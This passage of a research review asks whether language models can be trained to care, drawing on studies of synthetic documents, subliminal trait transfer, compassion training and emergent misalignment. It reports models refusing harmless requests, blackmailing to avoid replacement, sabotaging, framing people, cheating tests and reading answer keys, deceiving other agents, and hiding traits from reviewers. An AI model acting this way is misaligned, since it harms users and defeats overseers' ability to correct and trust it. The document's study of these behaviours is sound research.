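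Scenes also did poorly in experiments by Tice and colleagues, who rewrote public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and made another set of stories about a virtuous character. Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about high-stakes scenarios did. However, much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, and their events were less like the test. The model may also have been too small to apply a lesson from a story to a question about power. Stories can work in other settings. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports in *Teaching Claude Why* that fiction about admirable AIs helped, although demonstrations alone were often not enough.

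Plain statements are the hardest to judge because researchers have mostly mixed them with reasons, as Tice and colleagues did. Minder and colleagues come closer to testing them separately in their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When they put the comments in the third person or replaced them with summaries of the document, the model followed the constitution little better than the plain model did. A model may therefore need to practise speaking from a set of values, and reading about them may do less. This also fits the persona idea, since first-person text teaches the model how a character talks, while third-person text teaches it facts about the character.

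Reasons have the best support of the three, but the successful documents also tended to be more compact, closer to the test or in the assistant's own voice, and those differences could explain some of the results. A fair experiment would write each of a few hundred situations as a scene, a statement and an explanation of equal length, then train otherwise identical models, each on one version. It would test them on people and problems that none of the texts had covered.

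### Traits that nobody can see in the text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pick up a trait from text in which no reader would find it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student may then say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

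The likely explanation is that the instruction to love cats slightly changes the teacher's internal activity, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that starts as a copy of the same model can learn to pick those numbers through a similar internal change, which also makes it favour cats. A student with different internals would learn the same numbers through a different change that doesn't make it favour cats.

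The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change the whole model freely, and 87% of the time when training was limited to a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small add-on that could change the model in very few directions. Students trained without an adapter could also acquire the trait, given far more data, so Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the effect was a by-product of these adapters was too strong.

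But Nief and colleagues also showed that the acquired trait can be narrow. In one test, a student named its teacher's favourite, the wolf, about 50% of the time when its opening instructions matched those used in training. Without opening instructions, it did so 13% of the time, not much above the original 9%. A caring trait that depended so much on opening instructions would not be a stable disposition.

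Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different starting points. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer between such models, using small models whose histories the researchers could compare. They counted a student as clearly affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

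| What teacher and student shared | Students clearly affected | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting values, but not the order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training text, but not starting values | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes transfer through numbers much stronger. These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that a shared start is required. When Tang and colleagues let students learn directly from the teacher's probabilities for every word, related pairs had no consistent advantage. The signal was less hidden in that setup because those probabilities include the ones for animal names.

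Models can also pass on skills this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher model's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far worse than the teacher. A student from a different model family barely improved (9.5% correct, compared with 9.3% for its control).

It is less clear what student models learn from teachers that love a particular animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests cannot distinguish a student that shares the teacher's preference from one that is merely more prone to mention the animal. This difference would be crucial for care, because a student might often bring up kindness without being any more likely to help someone.

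### A second transmission gap?

Human families show a similar pattern. Parents' measured sensitivity leaves most of the link between parents' and children's attachment unexplained, and the numbers a teacher model writes seem to explain nothing about the student model's preference for cats. In both cases, someone watching the exchange would miss much of what is passed on.

Measuring a teacher's preference isn't enough to predict how much of it the teacher will pass on either. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at the beginning, and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups favoured bears about equally, but the first group passed on much less of the preference. Similarly, two parents with the same interview result can have children with quite different attachments.

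But the human gap is what remains after a calculation, and some of it may come from poor measurement or shared genes. In the number experiments, researchers know that something passed through the text, because the student received nothing else from the teacher. Students that start from the same model but learn from an unbiased teacher's numbers don't acquire the preference. A shared starting model therefore helps the student pick up a signal, while shared genes could make a parent and child alike without any signal.

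The traits also differ greatly. The students acquired favourite animals and skill at counting letters, and none of these experiments tested whether concern for another's good can be passed on in the same way. A child's attachment, by contrast, develops through months of being fed, held and sometimes misunderstood by the same person.

Hidden signals probably explain little of the synthetic documents' effect, because models unrelated to the students wrote them. Such signals could matter more when a company uses one model to write training text for another built on the same base. If the first model is caring, the second might pick up more of that care than the words show. It might equally pick up a trait that nobody wanted, and people checking the documents might find nothing wrong.

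## Does it matter how the model itself is treated?

For a model, the closest equivalent to a child's experience of being cared for is how people treat it, or AI systems in general. This treatment can appear in the text the model learns from or in the training process itself. Descriptions of exploitative users can make a model distrustful and deceptive, but no experiment has shown that good treatment makes a model kinder to others.

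### Treatment in text and in training

Training text can include stories about robots, news about chatbots and records of real conversations. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023 with 25 models. The researchers estimated that 0.9% of users' messages mistreated the assistant, for example by insulting it, threatening it or trying to force it past its rules. The conversations came from a service where people test and compare models, so everyday users may behave differently. A check of 29 messages that the detection software had not flagged also found four cases of mistreatment, so the true share could be much higher.

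During pretraining, a model may learn to predict both sides of a conversation in which someone insults an AI assistant. This is still observation, because the insulted assistant is usually a different model.

During a model's training, raters choose which of its replies they prefer, and testers try to trick it. It is unclear whether this is anything like being cared for or hurt. A hungry baby needs the milk it is given, whereas a rating reaches the model as a number that determines how its parameters change. When developers train on dialogues, they often count errors only in the assistant's replies, so a user's thanks or abuse affects training only through the reply that follows.

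### Documents about the people who use AI

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether what a model reads about its users changes how it treats people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on four sets of synthetic documents. The sets covered the same 1,625 everyday uses of AI in the same formats, such as news articles, forum threads and policy briefs, and differed only in the users' main motive. In the prosocial set, for example, researchers use AI literature reviews to make findings accessible to their peers and to practitioners, for the public's benefit. In the antisocial set, they use them to hide contrary evidence, mislead funders and disadvantage rival groups. Users in the third set pursue their own goals fairly, and those in the fourth just want to finish a task.

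The antisocial documents mostly describe users who exploit other people, with the AI as their tool, so training on them is more like growing up hearing that everyone cheats than like growing up abused. The training also changed what models said about how people treat AI assistants, but this measure is hard to interpret because gloomy text alone may shift the answer. A copy trained on stories of bad luck, with nobody to blame, gave a 52% probability to the answer that people manipulate and coerce AI, compared with 37% for the original model.

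Kumar and colleagues measured conduct with a trust game. The model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The game triples that amount, and the other player decides how much to return. If the model sends $4 and gets $5 back, it ends with $11 and the other player with $7. In a separate question, the model estimates how much it would get back if it sent all $10.

The antisocial models expected less back than the prosocial models and sent less to people in general and to AI users. Their distrust was specific to people. When a person had returned little in ten earlier exchanges, the antisocial models sent that person $0.08 on average, while the prosocial models sent $4.30. When a random device with the same record decided the return, the antisocial models sent $7.19.

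The antisocial models also saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. They helped less with harmless requests but more with malicious ones, where they scored 0.27 on a scale from refusal (0) to direct help (1), while the original model scored 0.03. If they had only become suspicious, they should have helped less with malicious requests too. They seem to have picked up some of the conduct they had read about as well as a low opinion of people.

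A simulated fishery supports the same conclusion. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes ten tons a month, the fish never run out. With five copies of the original model, the fish lasted 12 months in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one copy with an antisocial model, none of 15 groups lasted that long. The antisocial model took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. In every run it privately planned to mislead the others, and in one it called their agreed limit "a tool for manipulation, not a binding contract".

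Inside the models, prosocial and antisocial training differed in a similar way to how personas such as caregiver and altruist differ from personas such as saboteur and spy. But pushing a model along the combined persona direction changed the amount of money it sent by at most nine cents. So the change in persona doesn't seem to explain the gap in trust, although the researchers did not repeat this test in the fishery.

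### A small dose

Kumar and colleagues also mixed the antisocial documents into ordinary web text. When these documents made up 1% of the mix, models endorsed the bleak view of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after web text alone. That 1% was only about 130 documents, which each model was trained on roughly three times. But this was a short, late stage of training, and the same share of pretraining might have a different effect.

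The researchers tried two versions of the antisocial documents. The original documents often described the assistant as a weapon or a source of leverage. The researchers then generated new documents that included as little as possible about the assistant's role and conduct. At 1%, both versions led to 64.4% endorsement, but models sent a stranger $4.38 after the original documents and $5.41 after the new ones. At 100%, the amounts were $3.51 and $4.88.

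With only three training runs per version, gaps of this size could be due to chance. Some other gaps at the full dose are larger. The table below also includes a model trained on Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs.

| | Original model | Antisocial users | Antisocial users, little about the assistant | Misbehaving AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the bleak view of users | 7% | 98% | 100% | 8% |
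| Expects back from a stranger after sending $10 | $11.30 | $9.73 | $8.84 | $7.52 |
| Sends to a stranger | $1.54 | $3.47 | $5.14 | $2.90 |
| Sends to an AI user with a record of ten fair exchanges | $5.99 | $3.66 | $7.25 | $7.68 |
| Gives to a person who can return nothing | $0.00 | $3.02 | $9.39 | $6.22 |

The model's beliefs and behavior probably changed differently because the questions about users closely follow the claims in the documents, so the model can answer them by repeating what it read. The amount it sends also depends on what this particular player will do, how much repayment matters, and what kind of player the model is portraying.

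The amounts the models sent were only loosely connected to the returns they expected. The original model expected to gain $1.30 by sending all $10 to a stranger, yet it sent only $1.54. The antisocial model expected to lose 27 cents by sending it all, yet it sent more than twice as much as the original. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the antisocial version expected slightly more back than the prosocial version ($13.20 versus $12.60) but sent much less ($1.10 versus $3.40).

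A model's idea of its own role may matter too. Models trained on either version of the documents learn that people exploit one another, but those trained on the original version also learn that assistants help them do it. The two sets of models could therefore share a view of people but act differently. This is a guess, since some descriptions of the assistant remained in the new documents, and the two versions may differ in other ways.

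The last row of the table comes closest to measuring care, because the giver cannot gain anything, but it is also the hardest to believe. The model most convinced that people are exploiters gave away $9.39 of its $10, while the original model gave nothing. Yet adding one model with the same document training ruined all 15 groups in the fishery. All three kinds of documents in the table raised giving, so the extra training may simply have changed how models play this game.

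### Reactions written from a belief about oneself

Treatment might also affect a model by shaping what it believes about itself. In Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief such as "I am unlovable" shapes what people notice, how they explain events and how they cope. Wu, Li and colleagues tested whether a language model can acquire such a belief from training on brief reactions to everyday events (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, 2026).

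Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the reactions from the point of view of someone who believes they are worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. Each reply gave only an immediate response to an event such as a late bus, and very few contained a word naming the belief. They then trained separate copies of ten open models, each copy on about 340 replies written from one of these six points of view. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

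Clinicians wrote a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of questions that the training had not covered, such as how someone copes or why something happened, all ten models chose the reply matching their trained belief more often after training. The rate rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%, which is the rate expected by chance.

The researchers tested behaviour in three of the models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They trained the Llama model three times, which gave five sets of results. The table shows how much models with a negative belief differed from models with the opposite, positive belief.

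| Behaviour | Beliefs compared | Difference in percentage points | Larger than for the other pairs of beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of its own | Worthless and worthy | −6.9 to −15.3 | Yes, in every set |
| Answering "I don't know" | Incapable and capable | +6.8 to +15.8 | Yes, in every set |
| Expecting bad treatment | Unlovable and lovable | +11.6 to +14.7 | Barely |
| Share claimed in a negotiation | Worthless and worthy | −0.7 to −1.9 | Not in every set |
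| Share sent in a trust game | Unlovable and lovable | −3.8 to +0.1 | Not in every set |

On questions that both versions answered correctly when they had to choose an answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one, so greater honesty about what it didn't know can't fully explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues put most weight on the results for stating needs and answering "I don't know", which they had predicted. They discount several others. Models with any of the three negative beliefs expected worse treatment, so Wu and colleagues conclude that feeling unlovable had no clear effect of its own. They regard the changes in trust and confidence as general negativity. They also don't count the models' deflecting of compliments, because the training replies often played down good events. Contrary to their prediction, models with positive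 beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often.

Nobody treated these models well or badly. Training only gave them reactions that a badly treated person might have. When the researchers presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam instead of the model's own, the shift on the questionnaire was still 75–81% as large. Judgements about other people also changed about as much as judgements about the self, so "self-belief" may be too narrow a name for what the models learned.

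The study offers little evidence about helping others. In one small test, the researchers sent models 40 messages from people in distress. Models trained on emotionally neutral reactions advised seeking help less often than models without this training, by up to 33 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training a model to talk like an ordinary person, not to any belief the model has about itself.

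### Comfort and fear from the same person

Hryszko (March 2026) argues in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* that training on human approval can put a model in a position similar to that of a child whose caregiver is a source of both comfort and fear. The child wants to approach the caregiver but also needs to be wary of them, and developmental psychologists think this can lead to disorganized attachment.

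Human feedback rewards the model for pleasing users. Safety training also rewards it for refusing requests that look innocent but hide an attack. The user is therefore both the source of reward and a possible threat. Hryszko suggests that the model learns to flatter users in ordinary conversations and to turn to coercion when it faces replacement and flattery no longer works.

These two kinds of training conflict only when the model can't tell an attacker from an ordinary user. A bank clerk can learn to help customers and watch for forged cheques without becoming afraid of customers. Hryszko answers that disguised attacks closely resemble ordinary requests, which is why models sometimes refuse harmless ones. These refusals are good evidence that safety training can make models overcautious, but much weaker evidence that models relate to users as a frightened child relates to a parent.

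Hryszko's experiments varied a few sentences in the models' instructions without changing their training. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 each played an AI that manages a company's email. The AI discovers that the chief executive is having an affair and that the company plans to replace it. One version added neutral facts about the company. Another told the model that its colleagues trusted it and valued its judgement. A third said that staff doubted AI and that a review would decide the model's future.

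Gemini used blackmail or other coercion in 41.5% of 200 trials with the neutral text, 19.0% with the trusting text and 37.5% with the distrustful text. The other models did so too rarely for a useful comparison. In a further experiment, the trusting text reduced Gemini's rate of coercion from 42% to 20% when the model had a private space to reason. Without that space, the rate fell from 42% to 35%, which could be due to chance.

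The argument predicted that distrust would increase coercion, so the absence of that effect is a problem for it. The benefit of trust is also hard to attribute to appreciation alone, because the trusting text also told the model that nobody was testing it. A simpler explanation is that describing the model as a trusted colleague of 18 months may have made a better-behaved persona more likely, since such characters seldom blackmail anyone.

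Hryszko calls the comparison with attachment a metaphor and suggests testing the underlying claim by training models on different proportions of hostile and cooperative material. Without such an experiment, the idea that training gives models something like disorganized attachment remains an analogy.

### From being treated well to treating others well

The Gemini result is still the closest thing to evidence that good treatment can improve how a model treats someone else. But the instructions only described the good treatment, and nothing suggests that the effect would last in a conversation without that description.

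Treating a model badly during a conversation can make it behave worse. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report preliminary experiments in which they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers. The model expressed more frustration and became more likely to break rules, and the rate at which it read the answer key rose by 38 points. But reading an answer key doesn't hurt anyone, and repeated rejection also gives a model reason to think its method isn't working and to look for the answer elsewhere.

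Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, whose work Jhaveri and colleagues summarize, did measure harm to users. They identified a pattern of internal activity that responds to harm aimed at the model. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, models that had almost never chosen to harm the user did so in 25–75% of trials. Text that activated the pattern naturally never led to a harmful choice.

A lasting disposition would have to come from training. Training on text about antisocial users made models worse than the original in several ways, but text about prosocial users did not make them clearly better. Groups of five prosocial models kept the fishery going for 12 months in only six of 15 runs, while the original model did so in all five of its runs. When Kumar and colleagues let models choose between tasks, prosocial training weakened the preference for tasks that help the user or a third party,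 as did the other three kinds of training.

The prosocial models sent strangers more money in the trust game. But a player who expects repayment has a selfish reason to send more, so this is better evidence that the models expected good treatment than that they cared about the other player. None of these studies shows that a well-treated model treats others better.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of a model on the same conversations with the same assistant replies, changing only whether the users are patient or abusive. The copies would have to learn to predict the users' lines as well as the assistant's. Researchers could then give each copy a chance to help a stranger when doing so would set back its own task. They would need many training runs, because even among people the correlation between care received and care given is only about .12.

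## Does care learned in training reach new cases and last?

Training a model on examples of care can change how it responds to people and situations not covered in the examples. Whether the change lasts is less certain, because further training removed most of the effect in some experiments. The most direct test used compassion for animals, a value that ordinary assistant training largely does not address.

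### Teaching compassion for animals

For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained one on about 3,000 documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote from a template that varied the institution, subject and style of argument. The template included an invented finding that AI systems taught to be helpful, harmless and honest come to empathize with other species on their own. They trained the other copy on about 3,000 questions and answers about animals, for example whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer cruel treatment.

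The documents described animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider because it brings better results, such as higher crop yields, and never told the reader to care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh hoped that this approach would teach the model more than a set of phrases. But a model could also learn that kindness to animals is worthwhile because it pays, which would give it no reason to help an animal whose welfare costs money.

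They tested both copies on 26 questions. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. In another, a farmer asks for help scheduling a pesticide spray over 1,200 acres of corn without mentioning animals, so the model has to notice the danger to them. Gemini marked each answer on whichever of 13 criteria applied, such as whether it considered the animals' interests and suggested less harmful options. The score is the average share of criteria passed.

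| Unrelated training afterwards | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents gave a lead of 36 points, but training on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers removed it. Companies use far more examples than that in post-training.

Some of the compassion learned from the documents lasted, though, even after their advantage over the question-and-answer training had disappeared. In another experiment, the control model was trained on documents about building denser cities, produced in the same way. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on the animal test and the control scored 44.8%. If the scores from the two experiments are comparable, the question-and-answer copy also scored higher than the control.

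That copy gained 11 points from training unrelated to animals, so the test must partly reward clear and complete answers. The score of a Llama version with no assistant training rose from 10.2% to 17–20% after general instruction training, probably for the same reason.

### An uneven comparison

The first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens of text about compassion, about 27 times as many as the second copy's 0.19 million. The documents were longer, and the second copy learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. The first copy's early lead may therefore come from the amount of text rather than its form.

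The scoring is also open to doubt, because Gemini both wrote the documents and marked the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models each write 1,000 documents from the same template, training on Gemini's documents gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. They suggest that Gemini's broad training makes it better at writing about values. But Gemini may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing, and they have not yet compared its marks with those of human experts. They also wrote the test themselves while developing the training method. They chose questions that the documents did not cover, which makes it a better test of generalization, but questions written by outsiders would be more convincing.

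The copy trained on documents did better than the other copy at judging the scale of a harm and admitting uncertainty. It did slightly worse at pointing out harms the user had not mentioned, which is the criterion closest to noticing another's needs. A higher total score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has more of what a caring disposition requires.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh list among their contributions an increase in compassion that survives later training, which fits the comparison with the city-planning control. Their abstract also reports that the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples, which fits the comparison with question-and-answer training. We can't tell from either finding what would remain after the millions of examples that might be used to train a commercial model.

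### From animals to people

The animal documents made the model more compassionate toward people too, although they never discussed compassion for people. The model scored significantly higher than the city-planning control both before further training (p = .007) and after it (p = .009). In one question, an office worker is tired of a homeless person asking for money every morning and wants to make it stop. An answer passes if it shows compassion for the homeless person and doesn't address only the worker's convenience.

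This is the study's best evidence that the model learned something broader than opinions about animals. But the model may not have had to generalize very far. The documents kept repeating phrases such as "sentient beings", which include people, and Llama's pretraining data already included text about human kindness. Perhaps the documents made an existing caring persona more likely without adding much to it. Only about five of the questions concerned compassion for people, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

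The model also deferred less to users on this test, for example when asked what an AI should do if different people give it conflicting instructions. Its score on a separate benchmark of willingness to accept correction did not change. If the effect is real, it makes the model a little more like the mother in Hinton's proposal. Whether that is good depends on how well the model understands what people need.

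Compassion training did not clearly make the model more likely to forgo other gains to keep its compassion. When offered ten points of mathematical ability in exchange for two points of compassion, both the compassion model and the untreated model refused only about 20% of the time. The compassion model did seem more likely than the city-planning control to refuse such trades, so the results are mixed. They also cover only stated choices in hypothetical trades.

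### Helpfulness and coding

Later training might damage compassion less if it taught very different skills. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this with a Llama model already trained on 3,000 documents about animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general assistance, such as answering questions, summarizing and brainstorming, and another on 5,000 coding exercises. They then repeated the comparison using reinforcement learning, with 1,500 examples of each kind.

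| Test | Before further training | After helpfulness training | After coding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal compassion, English | 60.2% | 35.7% | 65.2% |
| Animal compassion, other languages | 38.6% | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Animal compassion, English, with reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Moral reasoning, English | 58.0% | 46.4% | 71.9% |
| Moral reasoning, English, Malay and Hindi | Not tested | 52.3% | 51.2% |

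All the later training examples were in English, but the difference in animal compassion also appeared in other languages. The coding copy scored higher than the helpfulness copy in Hebrew (55.6% to 7.8%), Vietnamese (57.8% to 17.8%) and Arabic (56.1% to 21.1%). In Portuguese, helpfulness training reduced the score from 61.9% to 18.7%. These figures are rough because each of these languages had only three to ten questions, but the coding copy led in every language with at least three.

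Seawell and colleagues think helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve giving people opinions and advice, and so may depend on overlapping parts of the model. Helpfulness training may also teach a model to avoid concerns the user has not raised. For example, when a farmer asked about a herd of wild horses damaging his land, the copy trained on helpfulness explained how to cull them and what it would cost. The copy trained on coding also discussed culling, but added fertility control, adoption and the difficulty of killing the animals humanely.

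The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not examine the models' internal activity to check it, and there is a simpler one. The helpfulness copy may just have become a worse model, and a model that can't write a sensible reply will look uncaring whatever it has learned about care. About one in ten of the helpfulness copy's replies contained garbled text, and when someone asked whether to support a distressed colleague, it answered with meaningless academic jargon. On questions that test whether a model limits its moral concern to things that could plausibly feel, the helpfulness copy's score fell from 56% to 22%, while the coding copy's rose to 78%.

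The experiment also didn't include a model that received the same later training without first reading the animal documents. Coding exercises might raise any model's score by making its answers more orderly. So although the coding copy still answered well, scoring 65.2%, the experiment doesn't show how much of that score came from the documents.

Training on coding doesn't always preserve compassion either. Reinforcement learning on coding cut the compassion score by about half, from 60.2% to 30.3%. Helpfulness training lowered it more, but the two training runs used different reward models, so the subject matter may not fully explain the difference.

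The results for moral reasoning are less consistent. The coding copy led by 25.5 points in English, but the lead disappeared when the researchers added Malay and Hindi. They attribute this mostly to Hindi, in which the coding copy replied more often and wrote poorly. But in that second run, its lead on the same English questions was only 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Poor Hindi can't explain the drop in English, so the apparent harm to moral reasoning in general needs another test.

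### Advising someone else

Larger experiments at Anthropic had more success in getting models to behave well in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct harmful behavior in earlier Claude models. In fictional tests, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of trials on average.

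The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant had behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new replies by instructing the assistant to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, and trained Claude on those replies without the instruction. The assistant in these examples was more likely to explain its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

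A less direct approach was to train Claude on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by avoiding oversight. This training also reduced the harmful actions to about 1%, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, even though it consisted only of conversations and the tests gave Claude a task to carry out and the means to harm someone.

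A model that explains why an accountant should not hide a loss has to give reasons, and those reasons still apply when the model itself has access to the accounts. A model trained only on examples of an assistant declining to hide a loss might learn a narrower rule. But the researchers also had Claude rewrite every piece of advice to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions remained at 19%, so the advice format alone was not enough.

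Success on the fictional tests could also be misleading. Training on similar scenarios lowered the rate of harmful actions but did not improve results on separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of bad conduct. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike the test. The model trained on advice did best overall of the experimental models on an older version of the audit.

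### Principles and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that acted well. A large set of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents made harmful actions 1.3 to 3 times less frequent. Many of the stories described how an AI set boundaries or handled criticism of itself in ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. The researchers are unsure whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

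The improvements also lasted through reinforcement learning. Models first trained on text about the constitution kept their lead over a model without that training, and reinforcement learning improved them further. But this reinforcement learning was meant to make the models less harmful. The animal compassion experiments were a harder test of durability, because nothing in their later training encouraged compassion.

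These tests still mostly measure whether a model refrains from harming someone. A model could refuse to blackmail an engineer without noticing that he is exhausted or offering to help him. The advice data is closer to care because the model practices thinking about another person's problem. But the researchers did not test whether this data made Claude more likely to notice a problem that nobody had raised.

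### When good documents don't carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) had less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and a second copy on the same number about AIs behaving badly. A third copy read neither set. The documents came from Tice and colleagues' experiments, in which reading about good AIs made models choose better actions. All three copies then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

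On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The differences mostly disappeared in conversations and were not significant overall when the models had to carry out tasks. One of the conversation tests measured sustained concern for people's well-being in difficult cases from health, law, education and other fields. The copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored highest on this test, followed by the copy trained on documents about good ones, and then the copy trained without extra documents.

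OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the possibility of bad conduct more obvious to the model, so that it learned more from later training. If so, a model that gives more caring answers after reading about caring AIs hasn't necessarily copied their values, because stories about uncaring AIs might have the same effect.

These documents explained why the AI had rejected the other action, so including reasons does not guarantee lasting results. The later training may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's experiments, because OpenAI deliberately excluded from it anything that would reinforce good conduct.

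Anthropic's own assessment had also become more cautious by December 2026. Lindsey (2026), who leads the company's research on models' internal activity, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team had begun investigating cases in which Claude attacked real people's systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

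This is compatible with the experiments with advice and stories, which found that some training data worked better than the rest on a limited set of tests. Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out. But Lindsey's description makes it harder to treat Anthropic's best results as typical, even of its own models.

### Narrow bad examples

Training on some narrow examples changes a model's behavior very broadly, but the clearest cases are of bad behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This is known as emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes later experiments that produced it in other ways, including training models to cheat on tasks.

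According to the persona account, training a model to write code that secretly leaves users open to attack can make it more likely to portray the kind of character who would write such code. The model has read about many such people, and they are likely to do other harmful things too. This could explain why the model also gives bad medical advice or lies about its plans, though the training doesn't tell it to do either. Other researchers have found features of models' internal activity that correspond to harmful personas and help control the effect, which supports this explanation.

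Experiments on cheating at coding problems give further support. Jose and Stastny gave models hints about how to pass faulty tests by ending the program early or copying in the expected answers. The models learned to cheat this way through reinforcement learning, and they became more deceptive and harmful in other settings. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, so that it no longer suggested a bad character, the models still learned to cheat but showed little of this wider change.

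### Whether good examples are as powerful

If narrow bad examples can make a model bad in general, narrow good ones might generalize too. Whether they work as well probably depends on how much an example reveals about the character behind it.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a conscientious persona over a malicious one. The malicious persona secretly leaves a security hole in its code half the time, and the conscientious one does so once in a hundred times. An example with such a hole is therefore 50 times as likely to come from the malicious persona, so it shifts the odds to 9 to 50 and lowers the probability of the conscientious persona from 90% to about 15%. If the example is instead a correct recipe, which the conscientious persona gives 90% of the time and the malicious one 75% of the time, the odds rise only to 10.8 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

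These numbers are made up, and training doesn't update a model's personas exactly like this, but they illustrate why good examples often have less effect than bad ones. Most good conduct is ordinary, and callous people do it too, so it reveals little about character. A good example could reveal as much as a bad one if it showed something a callous character would rarely do, such as giving up a reward to warn a stranger. This may be why Claude learned little from seeing an assistant behave well in a test, and more when the assistant explained its ethical reasons. However, a manipulative character can easily give such explanations too.

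A model that already chooses the kind answer 90% of the time also has less room to improve than to get worse, since it can gain at most 10 percentage points but lose up to 90. Good examples might therefore seem weaker than bad ones even if they affected the model just as strongly.

The comparisons so far don't settle the question. Text about exploitative users made models worse more clearly than text about prosocial users made them better. In the OpenAI experiment, good and bad documents had similarly weak effects on questions that didn't resemble them. Compassion for animals did extend to people, but the training documents described compassion across dozens of fields. None of these studies compared narrow good and bad examples that were equally unusual for the characters who produced them.

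### A belief that did not guide later learning

Even when a model appears to have adopted a value, it may not apply that value to what it learns next. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described cheating on coding tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. One began with the example of an AI that steered its boat in circles in a game to collect bonus points. The document presented the search for loopholes as a foundation of trustworthy AI.

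The documents seemed to work. The model spoke favourably about this kind of cheating, defended the view when challenged and approved of its own attempts. If it had really stopped associating cheating with bad character, learning to cheat should no longer have made its behaviour worse in general, just as the instruction permitting cheating had prevented this.

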